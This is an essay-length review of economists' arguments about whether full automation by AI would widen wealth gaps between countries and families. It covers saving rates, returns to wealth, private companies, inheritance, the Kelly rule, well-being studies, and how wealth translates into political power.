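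Korinek and Stiglitz describe how East Asia industrialized. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea to concentrate on rice, which it was already relatively good at growing, but it built up industry instead. Countries across the region began by exporting cheap, labor-intensive manufactured goods, learned from doing so, and moved on to more complex products. Korinek and Stiglitz don't expect this route to stay open, because jobs that companies can move abroad are often easy to automate, and highly automated factories may return to rich countries.

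If capital can produce without workers, an extra machine is worth about as much in a rich country as in a poor one. Suppose one country has ten times as much capital per person as another. If the poorer one grows at 5 percent a year and the richer one at 2 percent, the gap falls to fivefold in about 24 years. If both earn 10 percent on their capital and reinvest half of it, both grow at 5 percent and the gap stays tenfold. Trammell and Patel therefore expect catching up to slow or end. The remaining gaps could be wide. UBS puts average household wealth in Latin America at about $43,000 per adult, a sixteenth of the American figure, and its 56 markets exclude most of the world's poorest countries.

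Korinek and Stiglitz worry mainly that AI could devalue what poor countries sell. In their model, a poor country exports goods made by hand, and rich countries combine them with capital. World output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital, L is labor and α is the capital share. An invention that lets capital do more of the work raises α. If there are two units of capital per unit of labor and α rises from 0.33 to 0.43, world output grows by 7 percent, but wages fall by 9 percent, and so does the income of a country that lives entirely on its labor. Within one country, a government could tax the winners and compensate the losers, but no institution can do this between countries on a large scale.

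Korinek and Stiglitz are more cautious about the long run than Trammell and Patel's citation of them implies. They write that technology could leave convergence between countries "arrested, perhaps even reversed", and they think China may be among the winners. If the long-run return on capital is constant and labor is the only scarce input, owners of capital respond to a labor-saving invention by investing more, and wages end up higher. Labor loses permanently only if the gains go to the owners of something else that is scarce, such as land or minerals. Even if wages rise, the gap between countries wouldn't necessarily close, because income from capital could rise much faster.

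There is still little direct evidence of how AI has affected convergence. UBS finds that emerging economies' share of the wealth it tracks rose from 8.4 percent in 2000 to 28.8 percent in 2022, then fell to 26.2 percent in 2025. It attributes the decline to slower growth as these economies mature. A weak dollar also inflated Europe's wealth in 2025, so these figures are weak evidence of AI's effect.

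There is better evidence that industrialization was already becoming harder before recent advances in AI. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) cites the economist Dani Rodrik's finding that globalization and labor-saving technology have both contributed to a loss of industry in recent decades. Developing countries now risk moving into services before they have an industrial base to support them.

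Services could bring a similar difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023) presents a model in which the effect of an AI system depends on what people in a country did before it arrived. In a rich country, a system might take over routine office work and push people toward harder problems. In a poor country, where fewer people have had much education, the same system might take over the harder problems and push people toward routine work. If so, AI could take the better jobs before countries that hoped to move up from call centers to engineering could do so.

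### What natural resources could earn

A country doesn't need many workers to profit from oil or copper. Trammell and Patel note that American companies are building data centers in the United Arab Emirates because of its oil. But *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024) puts natural resources' share of the world's income at less than 5 percent, with no trend over the past half century. That share includes fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture, but not urban land, which would make it much higher.

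If natural resources earn 5 percent of world income, a small country with a large share of them can still prosper. A country with a thousandth of the world's people and a fiftieth of its resources would receive the world's average income per person from the resources alone. But if the poorest half of humanity owned every mine, oilfield and farm on Earth, they would receive only about a tenth of that average per person from them. In fact, they own much less than all of these resources. Trammell and Patel, following Piketty, say that foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources.

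Korinek and Stiglitz add that AI could lower the price of some resources by helping producers use less of them. Unless a resource is extremely scarce, this can leave exporters poorer in absolute terms. Korinek and Stiglitz expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

The stable resource share is weaker evidence about an automated economy than it looks. Trammell and Patel read labor's stable share of income as a sign that production needs labor. By the same reasoning, a stable resource share suggests that production needs resources too. Once robots can make more robots, ore, energy and land would be the hardest inputs to multiply, and their share could rise. Eden and Kuruc's figures cover a period in which the population doubled, so they can't show what would happen if the number of machines rose a thousandfold. Trammell and Patel expect the resource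 share to approach 100 percent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they say it may stay low for a long time before that. The length of that period would matter a great deal to resource-rich countries such as Chile or the Congo.

### Advice to countries outside the AI supply chain

On the June 2026 podcast, Patel asked what India or Nigeria should do, since neither makes leading AI models or the specialized equipment behind them. Imas said that economists, including himself, had neglected the question. He described a good outcome, in which AI spreads everywhere and gives poorer countries abilities they lacked, and a bad one, in which rich countries automate the production of goods they used to import.

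Trammell's first recommendation was to buy a broad range of foreign shares, starting now. A government could do this through a sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of the whole country, or it could subsidize its citizens' own purchases. He expects that if machines become productive enough to replace most workers, returns will be so high that even small savings would become substantial.

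The result depends on those returns. Suppose a country with an income of $1,000 per person invests $20 per person at the end of each year. After ten years it has about $250 per person if returns are 5 percent a year, and about $850 if they are 30 percent. At 30 percent, that $850 then earns about $255 a year, a quarter of the original income per person. That could matter a great deal to a poor family. But the same returns also multiply the fortunes of Americans who started with hundreds of thousands of dollars, so buying shares could protect people from poverty without closing the gap between countries.

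A fund would also have to own the right companies. Patel doubted that Nigeria holds much of Anthropic or SK Hynix, a Korean maker of memory chips, and argued that owning the large companies in the S&P 500 index isn't enough if the gains go to private firms. Trammell was less worried. He said that private firms account for well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and he expected the AI laboratories to list their shares before long. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic did so in November 2026.

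Imas thought much depends on whether AI turns out like electricity or social media. Electricity companies sell something everyone needs, but most of the benefit has gone to users, whereas social media platforms kept the profits. If freely available models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, he argued, every country would soon have access to AGI, and ordinary shares everywhere would reflect its benefits. These models would also ease one of Korinek and Stiglitz's concerns, that private companies hold much of the knowledge behind AI. But the models wouldn't supply the chips, power stations and robots needed to use that knowledge, and poor countries would lack these after full automation.

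Patel was skeptical of retraining, because a poor school system is often one of the reasons a country is poor. Trammell would also put buying shares first, given how quickly AI could arrive, but he wouldn't rely on that alone. If AGI takes decades, a country that didn't teach people to use the latest software would lose a lot. Imas pointed out that mobile banking is far more common in Nigeria than in Germany, and thought poor countries might similarly skip a stage with AI.

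## Why gaps in wealth would keep growing

Unequal ownership at the moment of automation wouldn't by itself make inequality grow afterwards. If everyone faced the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return, and nobody's wealth suffered a shock, each family would keep its share of total wealth. Trammell and Patel give 0.95 as an example of where the Gini coefficient for income might then level off.

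Trammell and Patel expect saving rates and returns to keep differing, however, and these differences compound. Suppose one family earns 20 percent a year on its capital and saves 90 percent of that income, so its wealth grows by 18 percent a year. Another family earns 15 percent and saves 60 percent of it, so its wealth grows by 9 percent. If they start out equal, the first family is twice as rich after about nine years and 53 times as rich after fifty. By then the second family's wealth is 74 times what it was, but its share of the two families' total has fallen from half to less than 2 percent.

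Most of this gap comes from saving. If both families earned a 20 percent return and differed only in how much they saved, the first would be about 14 times as rich after fifty years. If both saved 90 percent and differed only in their returns, it would be about 7 times as rich.

In an economy that needs workers, the first family's growing stock of capital would lower the return on everyone's capital and raise wages, and people without capital could save out of those wages. After full automation, neither effect would do much to narrow the gap. Even a small difference in growth rates would then matter if it lasted. If two fortunes start out equal, one that grows by 11 percent a year will be about 2.5 times as large as one that grows by 10 percent after a century, and 92 times as large after five centuries.

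The people who save most need not be rich today. Trammell and Patel say that people who persistently save more than others, for whatever reason, will eventually be among those with the highest incomes. For example, a family that began with a tenth of its neighbor's wealth would catch up in 29 years if its wealth grew by 18 percent a year and the neighbor's by 9 percent. Today's rich would remain the richest only if they saved more or earned more than everyone else.

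### Do the rich save more?

The argument depends on whether people with high lifetime incomes save a larger share of their income. People with high incomes in any given year do, but this is weak evidence, because some of them are having an unusually good year and saving for worse ones, as Milton Friedman argued in 1957.

Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes (2004), in *Do the Rich Save More?*, used three American household surveys to test whether households with higher long-run incomes save a larger share of their income. They used education, past and future earnings, and spending to estimate long-run income. Saving rates rose from zero in the lowest-earning fifth of households to more than 25 percent in the highest-earning fifth, and the pattern was at least as strong when they counted pension contributions and Social Security.

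Other researchers disagreed, partly because few surveys include many rich people or record lifetime earnings. Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, used a Federal Reserve survey that deliberately includes more rich households and estimated each household's lifetime earnings. Among households headed by people aged 48 to 62, the bottom 60 percent by lifetime earnings had wealth equal to about a quarter of those earnings, even counting pensions and Social Security. The top 2 percent had slightly more wealth than they had ever earned.

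Rising asset prices account for part of the difference. When Llanes and colleagues excluded gains on unsold assets, the ratio for the top 2 percent fell from 1.01 to 0.71, still more than three times the ratio for the bottom 60 percent. A 2021 Norwegian study by Andreas Fagereng and others found that wealthier families saved more only because they held on to assets that rose in price. Llanes and colleagues think the results differ mainly because the Norwegian study ranked families by wealth, which puts many retired people and young heirs near the top. The distinction matters little for Trammell and Patel's argument, because an owner who keeps shares that have doubled in value has more capital whether or not economists count the gain as saving.

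The gap in saving has also widened. *Wealth Inequality in the United States since 1913* (Saez and Zucman, 2014) attributes the recent concentration of American wealth to surging top incomes and growing inequality in saving rates. *The explosion in U.S. wealth inequality has been fuelled by stagnant wages* (Work in Progress, 2015) describes how saving collapsed among middle- and lower-income families over three decades in which their wages barely grew.

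All of this evidence comes from economies where most people live on wages, and some reasons for saving little might disappear if wages did. Dynan and colleagues found support for explanations in which poor households save almost nothing because government help is available only to people with few assets. A family that depended entirely on its capital would have a much stronger reason to keep it. So there is good evidence that the rich save more now, but it can't show how large the gap in saving would be after full automation.

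### Do the rich earn higher returns?

Piketty's main evidence that large fortunes earn higher returns comes from American universities, which publish the returns on their endowments. Between 1980 and 2010, endowments earned an average of 8.2 percent a year after inflation, and the largest earned the highest returns, according to a passage of his book that Shaplin (2014) reproduces. Like Piketty, Trammell and Patel attribute the difference to a large fund's ability to hire better managers and choose from more investments. Many investment costs are fixed. If it costs $1 million to investigate a private company properly, that is 10 percent of a $10 million fortune but only 0.01 percent of a $10 billion one.

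Researchers disagree about why larger endowments earn higher returns. *Do The Rich Know Better?* reproduces Piketty's finding but also compares endowments by their Sharpe ratios, which divide the return above that of a safe investment by how much the return varies. On this measure the advantage of size almost disappears or reverses, which suggests that large endowments earn more because they take more risk. Lerner, Schoar and Wang, however, conclude that elite endowments benefit from both their scale and their skill in choosing and timing investments.

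Investors who earn higher returns by taking more risk grow their fortunes faster on average. But small savers can take risks too, so this advantage comes from taking risks rather than from being rich.

Endowments are also a tiny and unusual group of investors. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) uses much better data from Norway, which taxes wealth and so records what every taxpayer owns. Between 2005 and 2015, annual returns were 18 percentage points higher for people at the 90th percentile of wealth than for people at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax. Debt explains part of this gap, since people who owe more than they own pay interest and usually have negative returns. But returns also rose steadily with wealth among people with positive wealth, and fastest at the very top.

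Differences in wealth, risk and other observable characteristics explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding each person's persistent tendency to earn more or less raised this to about half. Some people earned more year after year even on insured bank deposits, where risk should make no difference. Fagereng and colleagues think this reflects financial knowledge, the ability to overcome inertia and, for business owners, talent.

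Saez and Zucman, however, used American tax records to compare estates with the income their owners had reported, and found that the rich mostly earned about the same return as everyone else within a given class of assets. One exception in recent years was interest, which was 1.9 percent for the largest estates in 2011 and 1.2 percent for the whole economy. The rich could still earn higher returns overall, because they hold more of their wealth in shares and businesses and less in bank deposits.

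AI could remove the part of the gap that comes from knowledge. Trammell and Patel expect that everyone with the same budget for investment advice will eventually get equally good advice, so gifted investors will no longer have an edge. Richer investors could still pay for more advice, but that would matter only if the extra advice were worth having. The advantage most likely to last is access to investments that small savers can't buy.

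### Private companies and public listings

New companies often grow very quickly while still private. Their founders, early employees and private investors share in that growth, but most other people can't. Trammell and Patel call the growing importance of such companies the "privatization of returns". By their calculation, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent when they wrote. They give the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A worker couldn't invest in it directly through a retirement account, but the sultan of Oman could invest in it.

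Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to intangible assets, such as unpatented technology. Outsiders can count a company's trucks more easily than they can judge a promising algorithm, and publishing the algorithm's details would help competitors. Large investors can pay experts to examine the company in private. Small investors can't, so they offer less for its shares, and the company has less reason to go public. Growing inequality could strengthen this effect. If a few people owned nearly everything, few companies would pay to go public to reach "everyone else's nickels", as Trammell and Patel put it.

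Old fortunes don't dominate today partly because successful founders can become richer than heirs. Trammell and Patel expect this to end when AI systems take over the founders' work. The gains that now go to a person with an idea would then go to the systems' owners.

But the size of the private sector doesn't show that private firms earn higher returns. The Federal Reserve data behind the 19 percent cover all closely held companies, including family manufacturers and car dealers as well as AI startups. If private firms did earn 20 percent a year and public ones 10, the whole market, with 19 percent of its capital in private firms, would earn 11.9 percent. After fifty years, money spread across the whole market would have grown to about 2.4 times as much as money invested only in public companies. That is a large loss for savers shut out of private firms, but much smaller than the 53-fold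 gap in the earlier example. They would fall that far behind only people who owned mostly private firms.

Trammell and Patel acknowledge that small savers also invest in some private companies indirectly. Microsoft shareholders own part of OpenAI, and banks lend depositors' money to private firms, although depositors earn only a low, safe return.

On Patel's podcast in June 2026, Trammell said it's "already not that hard" to invest across the whole economy, and he guessed that the long trend toward easier investing would continue despite the recent growth of private companies. He thought AI might make it cheaper for companies to meet disclosure rules, and that companies would want access to more investors. The essay, by contrast, had expected the privatization of returns to continue if nothing else changed.

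Even when a company lists, it may already have done most of its growing. If a private investor buys into a company worth $1 billion and it lists at $1 trillion, the investment has grown 1,000-fold, ignoring any shares issued along the way. Someone who buys at the listing would match that return only if the company reached $1,000 trillion, which is more than all the private wealth in the world today. Unless companies list much earlier, the public can therefore share in their later growth but not their fastest growth.

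Patel still thinks that failing to invest in a few companies could be costly. He pointed out that a very small part of the economy a century ago produced most of today's value. Before index funds, which hold shares in hundreds of companies, a family that hadn't invested in those few companies would have fallen behind. He gave this as one reason the Rockefellers' descendants don't control everything.

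### How fortunes could stop dissipating

Large fortunes have also shrunk because people die and their heirs spend the money. *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?* (Carroll, 2000) compares what became of three American fortunes. At least 11 households on the 1995 Forbes list of the richest Americans included descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817. No household on the list traced its wealth to Robert Morris, who was reputedly the richest man in America during the Revolutionary War. Andrew Carnegie gave away more than 90 percent of his fortune before he died.

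Inheritance matters less today because most people can build wealth by saving part of their wages for retirement, and the capital they accumulate equips younger workers and raises their pay. After full automation, young people would earn little to save, and their wealth would depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it the parents passed on. Parents might have to hand over money much earlier. At 10 percent growth a year, an inheritance is 17 times as large if it arrives at age 60 rather than 30, so someone who had to wait could be poor for decades and then very rich.

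An heir who spent everything would also do more lasting damage than he would today, when his children can get jobs. Trammell and Patel think the family would find it almost impossible to recover in an economy without wages, so they expect parents to look harder for ways to stop heirs from spending everything.

Family trusts can keep a fortune together by giving descendants an income without letting them spend the capital. Fee tails went further, requiring an estate to pass intact from one heir to the next. AI might make such restrictions easier to enforce, since an AI trustee could be built to follow the founder's instructions and ignore an heir's pleas. Legislatures could still forbid these trusts, as most Western countries did with fee tails one to two centuries ago.

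Charitable foundations could grow in the same way. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. A foundation that spends only the minimum stays about the same size if it earns 5 percent a year, but it would grow by about 14 percent a year if it earned 20 percent. Trammell and Patel expect returns to be so high that the minimum would barely limit foundations' growth unless governments raise it.

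Splitting a fortune among many children would also do little to stop its growth. Over thirty years, the wealth of the first family in the earlier example grows about 11 times as much as the second family's. If the first family divided its wealth among twice as many children, each would still be more than five times as rich as a child of the second family. This is why Trammell and Patel reject the idea that groups with high birth rates will inherit the earth, at least if governments don't limit inequality.

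Mowshowitz thinks it makes little sense to talk about heirs in this setting, because technology advanced enough to replace all labor would probably also cure aging. That is a fair criticism of how the essay describes the future, but a cure for aging would make the gaps grow faster, because a patient owner who never died would never have to pass the fortune to someone less patient.

### The Kelly rule

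How fast wealth grows also depends on how much risk its owner takes. Suppose an investment has an even chance of doubling or halving each year. It gains 25 percent a year on average, but an investor who has $100, puts it all in, and has one good year and one bad year, in either order, ends up with $100 again. Over a long period there are usually about as many good years as bad ones, so the typical result of putting everything into the investment is no growth.

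Now suppose the investor puts in only half of her wealth each year and keeps the rest in cash. A good year turns $100 into $150, and a bad year then turns $150 into $112.50. She gains 12.5 percent over two years, or about 6 percent a year. If f is the fraction she invests, her typical growth is:

typical yearly growth = √[(1 + f) × (1 − f/2)] − 1

| Fraction invested each year | Average growth | Typical growth | Typical value of $1 after 100 years |
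|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 6% | 4.6% | $88 |
| Half | 12.5% | 6.1% | $361 |
| Three quarters | 19% | 4.6% | $88 |
| Everything | 25% | 0% | $1 |

Average growth keeps rising with the amount invested because a few extremely lucky investors pull the average up. Typical growth is highest when half of wealth is invested. The Kelly rule is to invest the fraction that maximizes typical growth, which is equivalent to maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. It is named after John Kelly, a Bell Labs researcher who published it in 1956. Trammell and Patel note that the rule isn't best for everyone, because a cautious person may prefer slower growth with smaller losses.

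Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone saves at the same rate and can buy the same investments, and at least some people invest in an approximately Kelly-like way, then the probability that those people own at least 99 percent of the world's wealth, or any other share below 100 percent, approaches one over time. If the rich can instead buy better investments than everyone else, the people who end up with almost everything must come from those who were richest at the start.

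In 1992, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that among investors who save at the same rate, those who maximize the expected logarithm of wealth come to dominate. They later studied markets where people choose how much to save and can trade every risk. If total output stays within fixed limits, the investors who survive in these markets are those with the most patience and the most accurate beliefs, whatever their attitude to risk. Output in an automated economy that kept growing would not stay within fixed limits, so neither result settles which investors would win.

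Selection can also be extremely slow. An investor who puts in 40 percent each year, instead of the 50 percent that the Kelly rule recommends, typically gains 5.8 percent a year instead of 6.1. If both investors face the same good and bad years, the Kelly investor takes about a thousand years to become ten times as rich as the other. If she spent an extra 1 percent of her wealth each year, she would fall behind. Over any period that people today might plan for, avoiding reckless bets and saving a lot matter much more than following the Kelly rule exactly.

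But Trammell and Patel advise anyone who isn't already rich and wants a large share of the future to take unusual risks and expect to lose, because nothing else offers a chance of catching up. Someone with a thousandth of a rich family's fortune who puts everything into the investment above each year for ten years has a 1 in 1,024 chance of multiplying it by 1,024, to about what the family started with. With the same luck, putting in half each year would multiply it by only 58.

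### People who want wealth for its own sake

Most people eventually want to spend their savings rather than let them grow, but Carroll argues that the richest Americans don't behave this way. If they were saving for retirement, they would spend their wealth as they aged or exchange it for an annuity, which pays an income for life. The average household over 65 had about 55 percent of its wealth in annuity-like forms, including Social Security and its home. For the richest 1 percent, the figure was 10 percent, and their wealth did not noticeably decline with age.

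The wish to leave money to children doesn't explain this well either. Only 2 percent of the richest households in a 1992 survey named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason for saving. Essentially none of the rich, elderly and childless people in the surveys said they spent more than their income, though the surveys included very few such people. Carroll concludes that the richest people save as if wealth were an end in itself or brought them something like power or status.

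Patel sees the same behavior today in Mark Zuckerberg, who could have Meta pay out its profits and spend his share on himself, but has the company build data centers instead. Trammell argues that people like this would eventually determine what the whole economy produces, because people who always want more capital will save more than people who are satisfied with what they have, and so end up with most of the wealth.

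Even a few such people would end up with nearly all the wealth. Suppose all families start with the same amount, and one in a thousand behaves like the first family in the earlier example, whose wealth grows by 18 percent a year, while the rest behave like the second. The faster-growing families would own half of all wealth after 87 years and 99 percent after 145.

Imas doubts that many people want to accumulate forever. He thinks the rich usually want their peers' admiration, and that this is why industrialists of the past built libraries. Patel answered that the industrialists gave their money away because they were going to die. Imas also argued that if people had nearly all the capital they wanted, returns would fall and the rich would spend more. But he conceded that he had no answer to the claim that a handful of people who kept accumulating could come to own most of the wealth.

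Trammell added that such people exist today, and that those in the past didn't take over the economy because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

### What could interrupt the process

The larger the differences in growth, the more heirs would have to squander their fortunes to stop the gaps from growing. In the earlier example, the fast-growing families' wealth grows about 11 times as much as other people's in each thirty-year generation, so they would keep gaining as a group unless more than nine in ten of them lost everything every generation. If their wealth grew by 11 percent a year and everyone else's by 10, only about a quarter of them would have to lose everything each generation to stop those gains.

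The size of the gap in returns therefore matters. Fagereng and colleagues found that parents who earn high returns tend to have children who do too, but that the children of the most successful investors are closer to average. If AI gave everyone similar returns and people differed only slightly in how much they saved, ordinary bad luck and extravagance could keep inequality within limits, much as they do in Piketty's model. Inequality would grow without limit only if the differences were large or if trusts and longer lives made losses rare.

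Changing tastes could have a similar effect. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay that economists treat what people want as fixed, although culture keeps changing it. A society might come to see endless accumulation as ridiculous or shameful. But gaps in wealth could keep growing even if most people changed their minds, because those who hadn't would keep getting richer relative to everyone else. The change would have to reach nearly all of the keenest savers, including any trusts set up to ignore such changes.

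Politics is the more serious obstacle. Mowshowitz expects that if voters kept control, they would tax or confiscate extreme fortunes. Better Than Random's *Let them eat Nvidia chips* objects that Trammell and Patel say too little about the transition. It argues that unless the transition happened overnight, people would vote for redistribution or revolt long before a few owners had robot armies to protect them. It cites the populist parties that already win elections in rich countries even though living standards are higher than ever. But populist anger doesn't reliably lead to taxes on the rich, and Trammell and Patel's forecast already assumes that governments don't redistribute heavily. The objection makes their outcome less likely but doesn't show a mistake in their reasoning.

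American history shows that politics can reverse the growth of large fortunes for decades. Adjusted for inflation, the average wealth of the richest 0.01 percent of families was only half as high in 1980 as in 1929. Saez and Zucman think the most likely reason is the New Deal, which brought progressive taxes on incomes and estates and stricter regulation of finance. Governments reversed many of these policies in the 1980s, and by 1988 this group's average wealth had returned to its 1929 level.

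## Whether inequality matters when everyone is rich

Wealth gaps can grow without making anyone poor. In the last section's example, the family that fell far behind still became 74 times as rich in fifty years. Several critics of the essay therefore ask what would be so bad about such a world.

Thompson thinks a world where machines can do every job sounds wonderful, because they could do every job for everyone and it shouldn't matter who owns the robots. But he expects that people would still compare themselves with others. He grew up in small-town Wisconsin, where his first flight, at about age ten, gave him some status because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets, so people feel worse off even though technology has made them richer. He thinks Trammell and Patel's real worry is this kind of envy. In a footnote, he adds that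 exploring other galaxies would help, because people wouldn't see what the explorers had.

Mowshowitz would gladly accept other people owning galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and neither he nor his loved ones aged or died. He cares most about how much people can consume in absolute terms, though he acknowledges that many people also care how they compare with others.

Scott Alexander treats the worry as a joke in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks there is only a small chance that a few oligarchs will capture everything. Even then, he says, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander was more careful in *Open Thread 415*, where he wrote that people need enough capital to get through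 the transition and that extreme wealth might bring some new options. But he doubts that going from a six-figure to an eight-figure fortune before the transition would bring much more than pride.

### Consumption, wealth and power

Suppose one woman owns a trillion dollars of capital and spends $10 million a year on herself. Her neighbor owns nothing, but the government sends him $10 million a year, and he spends all of it. They consume the same amount, but she has all the wealth. She also has far more power, because she decides what her companies build and can use the rest of her income to buy newspapers or support candidates, while he depends on the government to keep paying him.

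According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tom Holden argues that only inequality in consumption matters, so he would rather tax consumption than capital. One argument for this view is that a fortune its owner never spends on herself consists largely of factories and power stations that make things for other people, so taking some of it away could leave less for everyone. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), Holden says that when capital is essentially the only input to production, taxing it slows growth.

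Patel objects to the gap in wealth itself. In a follow-up that Mowshowitz paraphrases, Patel says it would be hard to justify a world in which early investments permanently fixed everyone's position. He would object even if ordinary people made $10 million a year while the heirs of Larry Page, a founder of Google, owned galaxies.

*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to agree with him. People often defend inequality as a reward for hard work and talent, or as something markets need to function. The essay argues that neither defense would hold once AI surpassed people at everything. That is probably right about the first defense, at least for heirs, but the second might hold in part, since Trammell and Patel themselves expect heavy taxes on capital to discourage saving.

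Mowshowitz doesn't think it matters whether the wealth gap is hard to justify. He sees no reason for every human mind to have a right to roughly equal wealth when more capable AI minds would have no such right. But he accepts Page's heirs owning galaxies only if politics is stable enough for everyone else to enjoy their $10 million in peace.

Trammell and Patel's essay is more concerned with power than Thompson's summary or Patel's follow-up suggests. They point out that two private firms grow 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, which adds very little to inequality. But if a few people owned most capital, they would also have a worrying amount of political and military power. Trammell and Patel want to redistribute capital itself, not just the income from it, because they think nothing else would keep "real power" widely spread.

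Trammell and Patel add that preventing concentrated power is presumably the main reason to keep private property after full automation. Otherwise the state could own all the capital, earn the higher returns that come with scale, and divide the income equally. Someone who cared only about equal consumption should find that arrangement attractive. Anyone who rejects it because it would make the government too powerful cares about power as well as consumption.

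Consumption is also a poor measure of how the rich use their money. If the woman in the example bought a newspaper to promote her views, economists would count the purchase as investment, and her consumption would still be $10 million a year. Mowshowitz similarly complains that much of what counts as investment is really consumption.

### Things machines can't multiply

Even people who care only about consumption have some reason to care about relative wealth. Tyler Cowen, who writes Marginal Revolution, expects good homes in good locations to become extremely valuable. If ten thousand people want one of the hundred houses around a bay, the hundred highest bidders will get them. If everyone became ten times richer, the price would rise, but there would still be only a hundred houses.

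Human attention is scarce in the same way, which is a problem for Thompson's argument. If people keep wanting human art and company, as he predicts, machines can't satisfy every desire, and the richest people could buy most of the best performers' or teachers' time. But demand for human work would also give people without capital something to sell. Thompson argues that anyone who expects people to remain envious in a world of abundance should also expect them to keep wanting human work.

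A commenter on Mowshowitz's post applied the point to the very distant future. If twenty people owned 99 percent of the universe and didn't share it, everyone else might live for only 100 billion years instead of 10 trillion, because matter and energy are finite. The commenter compared this to rich people taking all the timber and leaving the poor to freeze in winter. The arithmetic is right, but the argument works only if property claims last for billions of years. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could collect a tax from another galaxy.

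### Whether people in unequal places are less happy

Mowshowitz argues that inequality may not be a problem in itself. He cites a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones, which the social psychologist Nicolas Sommet and four colleagues published in *Nature* in November 2025. Conversable Economist's *Economic inequality does not cause lower subjective ratings of well being* (2026) explains that poorer people do tend to report lower well-being, but this doesn't show that inequality causes it. The meta-analysis tested whether people report lower well-being when they live in more unequal places.

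In a meta-analysis of 168 studies with more than 11 million participants, people in more unequal places were on average no less happy or satisfied with their lives. The effect was "practically equivalent to zero". Showing this means ruling out any effect large enough to matter, which takes much more data than failing to find one. Some of the studies had linked inequality to poorer mental health, but the average link shrank to essentially zero once the researchers corrected for publication bias.

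Earlier meta-analyses had found a modest link. *The association between income inequality and adult mental health*, a systematic review, describes two. One pooled 12 studies and found that the risk of depression was 19 percent higher in more unequal populations. If 10 in 100 people were depressed in a more equal place, about 12 in 100 would be depressed in a less equal one. The other pooled nine studies of general mental health problems and found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile.

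The new result is much better supported. The team asked other researchers for unpublished results and tried 1,536 alternative statistical models, according to *A meta-analysis challenges the link between economic inequality and mental health* (2026), an article from the LIVES Centre, the Swiss research center where Sommet works. They also repeated the analysis with a Gallup survey of up to two million people in more than 150 countries. Sommet and Elliot (2022), in *The effects of U.S. county and state income inequality on self-reported happiness*, had already found effects equivalent to zero within the United States. The main weakness is that about 80 percent of the existing studies were at high risk of bias, although the average effect on well-being was about the same in better and worse studies.

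The results varied with economic conditions. Greater inequality was associated with lower well-being where inflation was high and with higher well-being where it was low. It was also associated with poorer mental health in studies of people with lower average incomes. Sommet concludes that inequality makes other problems worse, and that governments should concentrate on reducing poverty.

People's impressions of inequality may matter more than the statistics. *Mind the gap* (2025), which uses data from 71 countries, finds that perceived inequality predicts well-being better than measured inequality does. This fits Thompson's point about Instagram, but the reason may just be that unhappy people are quicker to notice inequality.

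None of these studies could include a society like the one Trammell and Patel describe, whose income Gini coefficient might be 0.95, far above any on record. The people in the studies also lived in economies that needed workers.

More importantly, these studies measure how people feel, which is little evidence of who holds power. People could be content in a country that a few families controlled, and surveys would show no harm until those families hurt them. One of Mowshowitz's readers similarly objected that the question is whether very unequal societies stay stable enough to preserve democracy and property rights.

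### How wealth turns into power

Mowshowitz agrees that power is the best reason to worry about inequality. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, whose view seems to have shifted. Graham (2016) argued that inequality has good causes, such as successful founders, and bad ones, such as a lack of social mobility, and that people should attack the bad causes directly. In the later remark that Mowshowitz quotes, Graham says it is rational to fear that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy up news media. He says he used to be able to say that technology billionaires didn't do these things, but he has now seen all three under the current administration. He thinks most technology billionaires still just want to work on their products.

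In the Brookings Institution podcast episode *Can billionaires buy democracy*, Tenpas and West say that income inequality and the political influence of the richest Americans have both risen sharply over the past fifty years. They attribute much of that influence to changes in campaign finance law, notably the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling in *Citizens United v. FEC*, which allowed billionaires to spend unlimited money on elections. They argue that these changes, together with tax breaks for the wealthy and weaker labor power, have tilted policy in favor of the rich.

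This is evidence that wealth and influence can rise together, but it doesn't show how much a given fortune can change policy. The rich also sometimes lose political fights, as they did under the New Deal, although they still needed workers then.

Making everyone richer reduces poverty more than it reduces inequality in power. If one side in an election has $1 billion for advertising and the other has $10 million, giving both a thousand times as much still leaves one with a hundred times the other's budget. On Patel's podcast, Trammell said that some people may want wealth for political, philosophical or religious influence, and that this could become an arms race. Mowshowitz could be a thousand times richer than he is now and still have less say in how his society is run.

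Power can also make the wealth gap grow faster. A reader of the LessWrong essay argued that, beyond a certain point, the rich can use their money to get laws passed that take more from everyone else. The same laws could reduce the payments that make inequality seem harmless.

### Who would pay for the abundance

Even if machines could make everything for everyone, they would do so only if someone paid for the goods or the machines' owners gave them away. The investor Garry Tan argued in response to Patel that open markets work much better than redistribution. Mowshowitz replied that even if prices fall and quality improves, people without wages or enough capital will starve. If the price of a year's food drops from $3,000 to $30, someone with no income still can't buy it.

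Cowen argues that an owner who hoarded everything machines produced would make no profit, so prices would have to fall until other people could buy the goods. But if those people owned nothing and the owner had no use for their work, they would have nothing to offer him, and he would gain nothing by selling to them at any price.

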